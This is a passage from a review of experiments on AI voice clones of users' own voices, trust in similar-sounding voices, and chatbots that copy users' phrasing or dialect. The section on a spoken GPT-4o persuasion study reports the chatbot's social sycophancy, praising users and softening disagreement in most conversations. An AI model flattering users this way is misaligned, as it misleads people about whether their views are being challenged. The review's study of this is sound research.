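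Fang, Chua and colleagues built a system called Emotional Self-Voice. The user describes a goal they have failed to reach, or a habit they are struggling to form, and the sort of person they would ideally be in that situation. The language model GPT-4o writes what this ideal self would say, with sighs and words like "well" to make it sound natural. One speech system reads the text aloud with emotion, and another converts that speech into the user's voice.

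The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to hear the reply in a clone of their own voice, read it as text, or imagine what their ideal self would say. The group that heard the clone found the experience the most engaging and personal, and finished with the highest ratings for confidence and motivation. But resilience, confidence, motivation and commitment to the goal rose in all three groups, so much of the benefit may have come from thinking about the goal or expecting to feel better. Because no group heard the reply in someone else's voice, the clone's advantage over text could be an advantage of speech in general.

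In *Future You* (2025), 92 participants either met an AI version of their future self, as text, a voice or a realistic avatar, or were in a neutral control group. All three versions strengthened people's sense of connection to their future selves, so a voice was evidently not necessary for that effect, though it might still have added to it.

*AI Twin* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for practising English with an AI conversation partner. When the learner says something, a language model rewrites it in more fluent English, and the system speaks the new version in a clone of the learner's voice, made from about 30 seconds of recording. The conversation partner then replies to the new version. Twenty adults tried this system, a version that used a voice unlike theirs, and one that corrected their mistakes explicitly. Both versions that rephrased the learner's sentences produced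 more emotional engagement than explicit correction, and Park and colleagues found a further benefit from using the learner's own voice.

AI Twin also resembles the speech exchange more closely than the other clones do. The learner has just spoken, the clone repeats roughly what they meant, and the partner treats the improved wording as the learner's. On inferential theories, these conditions favor the feeling of having said the words oneself. But Park and colleagues studied engagement, so it is unknown whether the learners felt any ownership of the fluent sentences. Learners could also easily have told the clone's sentences from their own, because they had just heard themselves say the original.

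### Does the encouragement change behaviour?

In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) adapted Emotional Self-Voice for fitness training and measured how much exercise people did, which can differ from how motivated they feel. Every day for a week, 28 people held a wall-sit (sitting against a wall without a chair) for as long as they could, then did as many crunches as they could. Ten first listened to encouragement that the system wrote each day from their answers to a questionnaire and played in their cloned voice. Nine watched a video of their own face on the body of a fitter person performing the exercise well. The other nine received neutral instructions.

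The cloned voice had no significant effect on either exercise. He and colleagues measured progress as a percentage of each person's first-day performance. Towards the end of the week, the group with the cloned voice was an estimated 24 percentage points ahead of the control group on crunches (p = 0.145) and 47 points behind on wall-sits (p = 0.873). The video group was 62 points ahead on crunches (p = 0.004), but had no reliable advantage on wall-sits.

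The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect. For crunches, the range within two standard errors of the estimate runs from about 21 points worse than the control group to 69 points better. The set-up may also have favoured the video, since a crunch is easier to show than to describe. The audio clip played only once, before both exercises, so it couldn't be used to encourage participants as they tired. In interviews, many participants gave another explanation, saying that the clips sounded "funny or even distracting". The researchers dropped the cloned voice from the four-week study that followed.

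*My Voice as a Daily Reminder* (2024), an earlier experiment with alarms, had a more encouraging result. For two weeks, 63 people had a daily vocabulary exercise, and an alarm reminded them with their own voice, someone else's voice or a beep. Those who heard their own voice completed the exercise on more days than those who heard a beep. They also felt more alert and more uncomfortable. The two results are compatible, because an alarm only has to get someone's attention at the right moment, which an unpleasant sound can do well, while the fitness clips had to keep people going through an effort that began after the clip ended. Together, they suggest that a cloned voice may be better at getting Ana's attention than at motivating her.

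### When the clone is not convincing

Some of these disappointing results could be due to people not accepting the clones as themselves. A chatbot study suggests how much this matters, although its chatbots imitated users only in text. Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to an AI Mirror*, had 180 people with mild mental health concerns talk to a chatbot about their problems. Everyone first spent about eight minutes comforting a fictional friend who was full of self-doubt, which provided a sample of how they wrote and supported others. A third of them then talked to a counsellor named Sam, and the rest talked to one of two clones that posed as their future self. One clone copied their writing style, and the other also copied their way of giving support.

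The researchers found no significant difference in engagement among the three groups overall. They then divided the clone users by how believable they found the clone as a representation of themselves. The 64 who rated its believability at least 3 out of 5 were significantly more engaged than Sam's users, with average scores of 25.0 and 25.3 for the two versions of the clone, compared with 23.4 for Sam. Believability and engagement were strongly correlated (0.718).

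Shirvani and colleagues conclude that a clone has to be believable to be effective. Their figures also suggest that an unconvincing clone may be worse than none. The 120 clone users averaged 22.4 overall, so the 56 who did not believe in theirs must have averaged about 19.3, well below the average for Sam's users. However, participants rated believability after the conversation, and those who had enjoyed it may have rated it higher. The comparison is also between the more satisfied half of the clone users and all of Sam's users, including any who disliked him. An experiment that deliberately made some clones less accurate would be a fairer test.

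Participants' comments help explain why so many clones failed. Some people with low self-esteem could not believe that they would ever be so kind or wise. Others started to doubt the clone when it had no information about their jobs or relationships, and one concluded that it was "obviously not me". After such moments, people wrote shorter messages and avoided serious subjects. A more accurate voice or writing style would not have solved this problem, because the clone would still have lacked information about their lives.

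The effect of the clones didn't depend much on novelty. Ten weeks later, 66 of the 120 clone users talked to their clones again, and their average engagement was almost the same as before (21.7 compared with 22.0). The people who came back had not been unusually engaged the first time.

### A voice that interrupts one's thoughts

*Mirai* (Fang, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype wearable device designed to sound like the user's own thinking. Its camera captures what the user is doing, a language model describes the scene, and a second model compares the description with goals the user set earlier. If the user seems about to stray from a goal, the device speaks within about a second, in the first person and in a clone of the user's voice. For example, someone on a diet who reaches for a can of soda hears their own voice say "My body deserves better than this".

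Mirai would provide several cues that the words are the user's own. The voice is theirs, the pronoun is "I", the thought fits a goal they chose, and it arrives as they are making a decision. But unlike participants in the speech exchange, the user isn't speaking and knows they are wearing a device that talks. The researchers measured the system's speed over 100 interactions but illustrate its effect on the user only with invented scenarios, such as one in which the user pulls back from the soda and eventually takes an apple. They leave a study of real use to future work, as Dai and colleagues do for InnerSelf.

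In such a study, researchers could stop wearers shortly after a prompt and ask, as in the colour-naming test, what they had just been thinking. Some might report the device's sentence as their own thought. To test whether the voice caused this, researchers would have to use a different voice for half of the prompts.

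## Experiments on trust in voices that resemble the listener's own

Similarity-attraction theory predicts that people will like and trust a voice more if it resembles their own. Researchers have tested this mainly with the voices of strangers who happen to sound like the listener, and less often with clones of the listener's voice. Most researchers asked listeners how trustworthy a voice sounded, and only a few recorded whether listeners acted on what it said.

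### Measuring how alike two voices are

The speaker descriptions that cloning software uses can also measure similarity, because the angle between two of them indicates how alike the voices are. If a and b are the lists of numbers that describe two voices, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If the lists had only two entries, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

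People may not judge the similarity of voices as a neural network does. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, trained a network on about 1,000 hours of German speech and asked 94 people to rate how similar the two male voices in each pair sounded. For the median participant, the rank correlation between these ratings and the network's cosine similarity scores was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the disagreement came from inconsistency in the listeners' ratings. When another group rated the same pairs twice, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.57. Correcting for this raises the 0.37 to just under 0.5.

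The agreement was much weaker when one of the voices was the listener's own. Ninety people compared their own voices with those of 100 speakers of their own gender, and the median correlation fell to 0.11. They also gave lower similarity ratings overall than people who had compared two strangers' voices. Jaggy and colleagues suggest that people hear finer differences in a voice they know well, or that they like to think of themselves as unique.

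Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) are an older measure that describes timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices even at the same pitch and loudness. Software cuts a recording into short slices and measures the energy in each slice across frequency bands spaced roughly as the ear separates pitches. It then takes the logarithms of these energies and condenses their overall shape into about a dozen numbers. Because MFCCs come from a fixed formula, they also reflect the microphone and the room, which a network trained to recognise speakers learns to discount to some extent.

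### Strangers who sound like the listener

In their final experiment, Jaggy and colleagues recorded 93 people and played each of them clips, at most five seconds long, of 100 strangers of the same gender. The researchers chose strangers whose voices varied as widely as possible in how similar they were to the participant's. Participants rated how likable and trustworthy each stranger sounded, without being told what the researchers were comparing.

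Voices more like the participant's own scored higher on both scales. The median rank correlation with similarity was 0.15 for likability and 0.16 for trustworthiness, so similarity accounted for 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in one person's ratings. The paper also reports a figure of 19 per cent, but this includes differences between participants, some of whom gave higher ratings overall. Jaggy and colleagues divided the range of similarity into ten bands, and their fitted curves put ratings for the most similar band roughly 12 points above those for the least similar on a 100-point scale. Ratings rose faster towards the more similar end of the range.

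In an earlier experiment in the series, 98 people rated male voices that ranged from typical to unusual. Typicality had no effect on likability and almost none on trustworthiness (a median correlation of 0.04). It is therefore unlikely that voices similar to the listener's scored well only because they were typical, since a typical voice resembles many people's.

It is less clear that the participants were responding to resemblance. Cosine similarity predicted how much people trusted a voice slightly better than it predicted how similar to their own they thought the voice was. If people trusted the voices because they consciously noticed a likeness, it should have predicted perceived similarity better than it predicted trust. Either the likeness affects people without their noticing, or cosine similarity reflects something else that people trust, such as a familiar accent or a speaker of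 their own age.

Matching a listener's age or gender can have an effect by itself. According to the University of Michigan's *Sound familiar?* (2025), Qiaoning Zhang and colleagues showed more than 300 US drivers six short videos of a self-driving car whose voice explained what it was doing. They examined whether the voice matched the driver's gender and age, but did not compare timbre. Drivers felt a stronger emotional bond with the car if the voice matched their gender, and they also had more confidence in its abilities if the voice fitted traditional gender roles. A match in age mainly strengthened the emotional bond. The drivers gave opinions about a car they saw on video and did not have to decide whether to take control of it.

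### Sales pitches and recommendations

The marketing researcher Na Kyong (Kimberly) Hyun and her colleagues looked for the effect in more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money. (That total probably counts each investor's decision separately.) Entrepreneurs were more persuasive when their timbre was closer to the investor's. The study was published in the *Journal of Marketing Research* and is described in the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous*.

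The researchers also studied the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where they had recordings of the people asking for money but not of the people giving it. They therefore measured how close each speaker's voice was to an average voice, assuming that an average voice sounds familiar to more people. Hyun's 2023 dissertation, *A Threat or a Promise?*, reports that among 2,791 campaigns, those whose speakers had voices closer to the average raised more money and succeeded more often. The University of Cincinnati puts the gain at hundreds of dollars per contributor, which seems far too high for a site where many people pledge about $25.

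Investing and pledging are behaviour, so these results come closer to measuring reliance than ratings do. But the voices were not randomly assigned. In an interview for Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Hyun said that similarity in timbre still mattered after controlling for gender and pitch. Investors and entrepreneurs who sound alike may also share an accent, a home region or a profession, any of which could influence a deal. On Kickstarter, an average score might partly reflect a decent microphone, which well-prepared campaigns are more likely to have.

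The Kickstarter result also seems to conflict with the German finding that listeners place hardly any extra trust in average voices. One possible reason is that similarity has only a small effect. An average voice is only somewhat closer than other voices to any particular listener's own, so its advantage would be smaller still, and a study of 98 people rating short clips could easily miss an advantage that shows up across thousands of campaigns.

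Hyun's experiments avoid the problem of chance resemblance between voices. In five laboratory studies for the dissertation, participants trusted a recommender more, and were more likely to accept the recommendation, when the voice was closer to their own in timbre. This held for both human and simulated voices. The published paper includes four experiments in which participants listened to advertisements and again trusted similar voices more.

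On Kickstarter, the benefit of an average voice was smaller when the site's staff had endorsed the campaign. Hyun explains that people rely on a voice when they have little other information. Ana has seen dozens of her assistant's drafts and knows how often it gets the date wrong, so its voice should affect her judgement less than a new user's.

### Following advice and believing claims

In a doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Voice Similarity on Cognitive Processes*, Jaggy (2026) directly tested whether people rely more on advice given in a voice similar to their own. Participants had an incentive to find treasure hidden behind three houses, and three advisors told them where to look. One advisor predicted better than the other two. Jaggy used recordings of about 600 people saying phrases such as "There is a treasure" and "There is a spider" to give this advisor a voice that was either similar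 to the participant's or of average similarity. The similar voice did not make participants significantly more likely to follow the advice.

Two simpler experiments used two equally good advisors, one of whom sounded like the participant. In both, the similar voice's effect on how often participants followed its advice depended on whether that advisor appeared at the top or bottom of the screen. Jaggy counts this as a subtle effect on decisions. People may use a similar voice to choose between equally good advisors but ignore it when one is better, which would fit Hyun's result with staff endorsements. But an effect that depends on screen layout is weak evidence that Ana would obey a voice like her own.

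The thesis also examines the illusory-truth effect, people's tendency to think a statement is more likely to be true if they have heard it before. Jaggy played participants trivia statements such as "Paris is the capital of Germany" once or twice, in a synthetic voice that was either similar to their own or average. Participants judged false statements true more often when they heard them twice in a similar voice, although the interaction between repetition and voice was only marginally significant. The result is worth replicating in a larger study because an assistant that reads drafts aloud after each correction often repeats itself.

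An experiment with a voice assistant found the opposite effect on persuasion. According to Neuroscience News' *Siri and Alexa Reimagined*, Eugene Snyder, Shyam Sundar and colleagues had 401 people listen to an assistant that gave false information about COVID-19, including the vaccines. The assistant's voice was either extroverted (louder, faster and lower-pitched) or introverted. One group received a voice at random, and a second group chose from five voices. The researchers told the third group that the assistant had been matched to each person's personality, but they assigned it at random, so only some of these participants got a real match.

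People who felt the assistant's personality was like theirs found it more attractive, and those who had also chosen the voice found it more credible. Yet among unvaccinated people whose assistant had been matched to them automatically, as many as 38 per cent became more favourable to vaccination after hearing misinformation about it. Sundar attributes this to people listening more carefully to an assistant that resembles them, and so noticing that it is trying to persuade them.

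The 38 per cent probably represents only about 14 people. About 27 per cent of the sample, or 108 people, were unvaccinated, which would be 36 in each of the three groups if they were spread evenly. The number would be lower still if the figure covers only those with a real match. Being told that a company has tailored a voice to one's personality might also arouse suspicion, whatever the voice sounds like. The experiment is still a useful warning against treating trust ratings as a measure of influence, although it measured stated attitudes and did not track who later got vaccinated.

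A voice can also resemble the listener's in personality rather than timbre, but it is doubtful that this affects how much the listener likes it. In *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of the most introverted and most extraverted people in an earlier study. Each of 146 students heard two of the clones read a passage about job burnout. The students' own extraversion had no significant correlation with how much they liked the first voice they heard (0.12, p = 0.149). However, this result combines ratings of introverted and extraverted voices, and similarity-attraction predicts opposite trends for the two, because extraverts should prefer extraverted voices and introverts should prefer introverted ones. A fairer test is to look only at the 78 students who heard an extraverted voice first, and the correlation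 was not significant among them either.

### Clones of the listener

A cloned voice resembles the listener's own much more closely than any stranger's voice in these experiments. In *Your robot, my voice*, Kuch, Heisler and colleagues (2025) had 50 people act out a scripted conversation with a gender-ambiguous robot head about preparing a meeting. Each participant had the conversation three times, once with each of three robot voices: a clone of the participant's voice, a voice that other researchers had designed to suit a similar robot, and a contrasting voice. The researchers had recorded participants reading five sentences aloud beforehand, but told them only that the recording would help to "prepare the interaction".

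| Average rating (1 to 5) | Clone of the participant | Voice designed for the robot | Contrasting voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likability | 3.61 | 3.57 | 3.18 |
| Familiarity | 2.70 | 2.66 | 2.31 |
| Human-likeness | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.59 |
| Fit with the robot | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.26 |

Participants found the clone significantly more likable than the contrasting voice, by about half a standard deviation. The difference in familiarity was not significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. Kuch and colleagues see the result as support for similarity-attraction, but they created the contrast mainly through gender. People with deeper voices heard a distinctly female voice, and people with higher voices heard a distinctly male one. Participants may therefore have preferred the clone because it matched their gender, as in Zhang's videos, or because the contrasting voices were exaggerated.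 Some compared theirs to a film dubbing actor or a cowboy. The voice designed for the robot did as well as the clone, although it was not modelled on any participant. A fairer comparison would use a clone of a stranger of the same gender and a similar age. The study also measured liking rather than trust, and participants were not given any advice to follow.

In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Of these people, 47 rated the recordings and clones of themselves and their friend for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. They rated the clones as less trustworthy than the recordings or about equally trustworthy, whereas strangers tended to prefer the clones. The 47 participants also tended to rate their friend's voice above their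 own.

That preference counts against a simple version of similarity-attraction, which predicts that Ana would like her own voice best. Affection and familiarity may matter more than likeness, in which case she might do better with an assistant that sounds like Tom. As with Kuch's robot, the participants gave ratings, which don't show whose advice they would have taken.

### Similar or identical?

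If people trust voices like their own but dislike hearing themselves, trust might rise with similarity up to a point and then fall. Hyun raised this possibility in the interview with Nautilus, comparing it to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at something almost but not quite human. This is a conjecture because none of the AI voices in her experiments sounded exactly like the participant.

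Trust showed no sign of peaking and then falling as strangers' voices became more similar to the listener's. In the German ratings, it rose fastest among the most similar voices, but these were still other people's, so trust could begin to fall somewhere between a close match and the listener's own voice. Rosi and colleagues tested voices in that range and found that listeners gave higher ratings on every scale to clones they thought sounded more like the original speaker. This is evidence against a steady decline in ratings as a voice approaches the listener's own, although listeners may have judged a clone to be accurate because they thought it sounded good.

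Alternatively, trust may dip when a voice is almost identical to the listener's own, then recover once the copy is perfect. Such a dip would explain why Rosi's participants rated recordings of familiar voices at least as highly as clones. So would ordinary flaws in the clones, such as odd intonation, which people notice more readily in a voice they know well. Better software will solve the problem if flaws are the cause, but will make it worse if people dislike being copied at all.

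Only five of the 50 people in the robot study recognised their own voice before the researchers raised the subject. When asked directly, three more said they had noticed it. After the researchers revealed that one of the voices was a clone of the participant's own, 38 identified it correctly. During the conversations, then, most people heard the clone only as a pleasant voice of their own gender. One of the few who recognised it found it "very familiar, but also a bit eerie". Discomfort may therefore depend more on whether listeners realise the voice is a copy of their own than on how close the copy is.

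None of these experiments measured trust as a voice went from resembling the listener's own to being identical to it. The mixtures that Shimizu and colleagues made cover much of that range, but participants judged only whether they could hear themselves, and even the unmixed clones were barely convincing. Testing an identical voice would require better clones or real recordings. Researchers would also have to tell half of the participants whose voice it was, and include a task in which following bad advice has a penalty. *From Voice to Self* (2026), a review article, calls the self-voice a "relatively neglected topic" in psychology, which may be why nobody seems to have run such an experiment. The results would matter to Ana because she made the recording herself and knows whose voice she is hearing, unlike most of the people who gave similar voices good ratings.

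## Experiments on chatbots that copy the user's phrasing

An assistant can copy a user's phrasing without a voice recording and without the user knowing. Designers who hope this will make users trust the assistant rely largely on research about people, who tend to use more similar wording as they talk to each other.

### Matching between people

Much of this research uses the language style matching (LSM) score, which compares how often two parties use function words. If pronouns make up 12 per cent of a user's words and 8 per cent of the assistant's, their score for pronouns is 1 − 4/20, or 0.80. Researchers then average the scores for several categories of function words, often nine. The assistant could match the user's pronoun rate by using four more pronouns per hundred words, which the user would probably never notice.

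Most findings about language style matching (LSM) are correlations, and they are mixed. Kate Niederhoffer and James Pennebaker (2002) found that students chatting online in pairs matched each other's function words, but pairs that matched more closely did not rate their conversations more highly. Molly Ireland and colleagues (2011) found that speed-daters were more likely to want to meet again if their language matched closely, and that couples whose instant messages matched closely were more likely to be together three months later. In both groups, the liking may have caused the matching.

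The evidence on trust is also correlational. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019) summarizes text-chat studies by Lauren Scissors and colleagues, in which partners who trusted each other repeated more of the same words. Positive words accounted for much of this link. Partners who had more negative words in common trusted each other less, so a high level of word matching can accompany either trust or distrust.

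A restaurant experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. Rick van Baaren and colleagues (2003) had a waitress repeat some customers' orders word for word, and those customers left larger tips than the others. But repeating an order also reassures customers that they will get the right meal, and tips don't measure trust.

Between people, shared wording can be a sign that someone has been listening. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compares humans and AI agents in a game where partners describe things to each other over many rounds. Among humans, a measure of shared wording rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.3 over 30 rounds, but it usually stayed near zero when the researchers paired transcripts of people who had never played together. Among AI agents, it was close to 1 from the start, whether or not the agents had been partners. If people like having their wording matched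 because it shows attention, they may be less impressed by a machine that would have used the same words with anyone.

People also seem to do little to match a chatbot's style. In *Mind the Style* (2026), some participants used a friendly version of a chatbot and others used a more direct one. The two groups wrote in almost identical styles (cosine similarity 0.99), and neither group's style resembled the chatbot's. So any matching in Ana's conversations would have to come mostly from the assistant.

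### An early voice agent

Hoegen and colleagues built a voice agent that matched its user in wording and delivery. For each reply, it ranked ten candidate sentences by how closely they resembled the user's recent speech in length, repetition and use of pronouns. It also adjusted its pitch, loudness and speed to match the user's. It averaged the user's style over the last five utterances to avoid sudden shifts.

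Thirty people talked to the agent for an average of 18 minutes about subjects such as films and a trip to London. For half of them, the matching was switched off. Matching had no significant effect on people's trust in the agent (p = 0.22) or their rating of the interaction. The researchers had predicted that matching would matter more to people with what the linguist Deborah Tannen calls a "high consideration" style, who speak more hesitantly and leave longer pauses. Among these people, the average trust rating was 4.56 with matching and 3.6 without it (p = 0.027). Faster and louder "high involvement" speakers gave average ratings of about 4.3 with or without matching.

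The comparison among considerate speakers involved only nine people with the matching agent and five without. The two kinds of speaker also did not differ significantly in their response to matching (p = 0.079). The agent sometimes replied before the user had finished, though less often with people who left longer pauses. Considerate speakers may therefore have been the only ones for whom the agent worked well enough for a subtle effect to show.

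*Designing Style Matching Conversational Agents* (Aneja, McDuff and colleagues, 2019) describes difficulties in building this agent and a second one with an animated face. If the voice follows the user's too quickly, it can sound forced. If it follows too slowly, it may sound excited about something after the user has moved on. An agent that matches everything will also match anger, which could turn a user's irritation into a quarrel. The researchers did not measure these effects, but two people who used the animated agent disliked having their facial expressions copied.

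### The adaptation paradox

Brandt and Wang ran a larger test of mirroring in text, in which 162 adults in the United States chatted with a companion chatbot about everyday subjects for ten minutes. The 3×2 design combined three avatar conditions with two writing styles, making six groups of about 27 people. Participants had no avatar, chose one of seven animal pictures, or described an avatar for an image generator to draw.

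With the fixed style, the chatbot followed a single instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". With the adaptive style, software counted the function words in the user's last five messages before every reply and converted the counts into an instruction about tone, for example to be casual, friendly and social. The researchers did not tell participants which style they had.

People found the adaptive style less satisfying than the fixed style (d = 0.35, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations), less personal and less humanlike, although Brandt and Wang had predicted that people would prefer it. They also thought that it adapted to them less, rating it 3.74 out of 5 for adaptiveness, against 4.14 for the fixed style (d = 0.48). Brandt and Wang call this the "adaptation paradox". The difference in trust narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

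The evidence that people liked the adaptive style less is fairly weak. The researchers tested seven outcomes, and none of the differences in satisfaction, personalisation and humanlikeness would be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The evidence that people thought the adaptive chatbot adapted less is stronger (p = 0.003).

People who had generated their own avatar reported more rapport with the chatbot than people who had picked one from the gallery (3.96 compared with 3.53 out of 5). Brandt and Wang suggest that creating an avatar made people feel that the chatbot was partly theirs, so they were less inclined to evaluate it with detachment. But neither group differed significantly from people with no avatar, so picking from the gallery may have lowered rapport as much as generating an avatar raised it. People who had used the gallery were also more likely to talk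 about the AI itself, and those conversations tended to have the lowest rapport.

### Unstable character or poor matching?

Brandt and Wang attribute the paradox to the adaptive chatbot's style changing too often for it to seem like one character, which violated users' expectations. They asked participants whether the chatbot's style had been consistent, but the paper does not report the answers, which would have been an obvious check on this explanation.

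The matching method is at least as likely to be the problem. Average LSM did not differ significantly between the two styles, perhaps because a language model with a fixed instruction still picks up some of its user's wording. Matching declined during conversations with the fixed style and was better sustained with the adaptive one, but the gap grew by only 0.006 per turn, or 0.06 over ten turns. In the pronoun example, a gap of 0.06 is about the difference between an assistant that uses 8 per cent pronouns and one that uses 9 per cent.

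People are unlikely to have noticed such a small difference in matching. They may instead have reacted to the changing instructions about tone. Counting pronouns and articles is a crude way to decide how casual someone wants a reply to be, and a chatbot that was always instructed to be friendly may have been more pleasant to talk to.

*Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (Schaaij et al., 2025) describes a better method. In a travel-planning experiment, Srivastava and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo directly either to reuse the user's words and idioms or to avoid them. The two versions had significantly different alignment scores, a contrast that an experiment on trust would also need.

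The chat may also have been too short for people to notice the chatbot adapting to them. That could explain why the adaptive style had no advantage, but not why people liked it less. A longer conversation could help by giving the matching more time to build up, or hurt by giving users more time to notice any inconsistency.

One way to test the explanations would be to give some people a chatbot that copies the style of another participant's messages. Its tone would change just as often but would match the user only by chance. If people disliked it as much as the adaptive chatbot, the matching itself would not be the problem. Brandt and Wang also suggest spreading each change over several turns. This should help if users want a stable character, but it would help less if the chatbot's instructions about tone were poorly chosen.

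A chatbot's style seems to affect trust only slightly, so even a good experiment might find little. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), trust did not differ significantly among eight chatbots with different personalities (p = 0.06), although people trusted pessimistic ones slightly less than optimistic ones. *Vibe Check* (2025) reports that a closer match between the personalities of user and chatbot explained an additional 2.5 per cent of the variation in trust (p = 0.049). Studies with 30 or even 162 participants could easily miss effects of this size.

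### Dialect and slang

Copying the user's phrasing carries a further risk when that phrasing belongs to a group that others have mocked for how it talks. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) studied 498 Black Americans who spoke African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ people who knew queer slang. Participants watched a short video and answered difficult questions about it, such as what colour a woman's watch was. For each question, they could accept an assistant's suggestion or work out the answer themselves. Each participant did this with two assistants, one using standard American English and the other using the group's dialect or slang.

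| Measure | Speakers of African American English | Speakers of queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance (share of suggestions accepted) | Higher with standard English (d = 0.12) | No significant difference |
| Trust | Higher with standard English (d = 0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher with standard English (d = 0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower with standard English (d = 0.21) | Lower with standard English (d = 0.245) |
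| Social presence (feeling connected to the assistant) | No significant difference | Higher with slang (d = 0.23) |

The effects are small, but a bad imitation can't fully explain them. The figures include only the roughly 800 participants who thought the assistant had used the dialect or slang successfully, so Black participants trusted it less even when they recognised the dialect as their own.

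Some participants enjoyed the copying. One said the assistant's answers "felt more like me talking", and another liked "being called diva". Others described it as a joke or a mockery of their community, and one disliked the idea of an AI using such language if its programmer wasn't Black. Basoah and colleagues classed only 1.4 per cent of comments from speakers of African American English as about disrespect, and 5.3 per cent of those from speakers of queer slang. Far more people praised the standard assistant for being formal or easy to understand. Many may therefore have preferred it because it suited a factual task, without feeling insulted by the other one.

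In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 228 Black Americans to judge passages without telling them whether a person or a language model had written each one. On average, the judges did not find the models' African American English mocking or offensive, though they found Llama 3's continuations of tweets slightly mocking.

The same researchers surveyed 104 Black Americans about when they would want an assistant to use the dialect. They mostly favoured standard English or a switch they could control themselves. Standard English was the most popular choice for email, while more people accepted automatic detection of their dialect in text messages. Context also matters when Ana's assistant writes for her, since the style she uses with Tom might embarrass her in a letter to her landlord.

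The results also depend on whether the assistant writes or speaks. In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), speakers of African American English rated prepared conversations with chatbots that used the dialect to different degrees. Among the written chatbots, the one using standard English scored best on every quality, especially trustworthiness and suitability for its role. The chatbots that used the most dialect respelled many words to show pronunciation, and the researchers think this made them seem exaggerated and offensive.

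The most successful spoken chatbot combined standard grammar with an African American accent, and raters preferred it to one with a standard accent. An accent can make a chatbot sound familiar without any odd spellings. However, only 12 people rated the written chatbots and only eight rated the spoken ones, and all of them judged conversations they had not taken part in.

People may want an assistant to use some features of their dialect but not others. In *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), linguists and other native speakers of several varieties of English marked which grammatical features on a list an assistant should use. They rejected up to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the dialect. All of them recognised the filler "like" as common in speech, for instance, but said that an assistant should not use it.

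The researchers then showed native speakers of six dialects two versions of the same reply. The first used only the grammar that the earlier group had approved for assistants, and the second used the grammar of ordinary users. Both could include local vocabulary and spelling, such as "car park" for "parking lot". The native speakers preferred the first version in 81 per cent of pairs and the second in 4 per cent. They objected to features such as "youse", which they considered normal for a user but wrong for an assistant. The study measured preference and not trust, but it suggests that an assistant can adopt a user's words without copying everything about the user's speech.

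Nearly all of this evidence concerns English. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) notes that researchers have not systematically studied technology that replies in the German dialects of South Tyrol, in northern Italy. Speakers there also know Standard German and may be content to use it with machines.

### Does accommodation persuade?

A chatbot can also accommodate its users by agreeing with them, which may matter more for persuasion than copying their words. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The AI's Poker Face*, using spoken conversations between people in the UK and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 616 participants first rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then discussed the subject with the chatbot for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views.

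The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to defend one side, the other, or no particular position. Compared with the control group, participants moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the chatbot defended that view and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it defended the opposite view. When it had no assigned position, participants still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

Another AI model checked the transcripts for what the researchers call social sycophancy, in which the chatbot praises users or softens its disagreement so much that it never really challenges them. People whose chatbot did this felt they agreed with it more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive. But their opinions did not change significantly more than other people's.

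This is weak evidence that accommodation has no effect on opinions. The chatbot was sycophantic in roughly nine out of ten conversations, leaving few others for comparison, and the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random. Their estimate is also compatible with an effect of nearly half a point in either direction, which is larger than the chatbot's effect when it had no assigned position. The study does show that people's sense of being persuaded is a poor guide to how far their opinions have moved, because participants found the chatbot about equally persuasive whichever side it took.

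The experiment also did not test phrasing. A chatbot could copy a user's wording while disagreeing with them, or agree with them in formal, bureaucratic language. Studies of mirroring need to vary wording and agreement separately, because users may think they like the wording when they actually like hearing their own opinions.

### When mirroring raises or lowers trust

None of these experiments found that copying users' phrasing increased their average trust in a chatbot. The best evidence of a benefit is the gain among Hoegen's considerate speakers, which comes from 14 people. The evidence of harm is stronger, because hundreds of Black Americans trusted an assistant less when it wrote in African American English. However, that assistant used a dialect associated with their group and had not learned it from their messages.

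Mirroring is most likely to help when it is slight and gradual and the conversation is casual. Some users in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) preferred a "rougher" style because it seemed more authentic and closer to how they talked with friends. Agreeing with the user may also make up for a cold manner. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) cites work by Sun and Wang in which agreeable behaviour increased trust when a model was less friendly.

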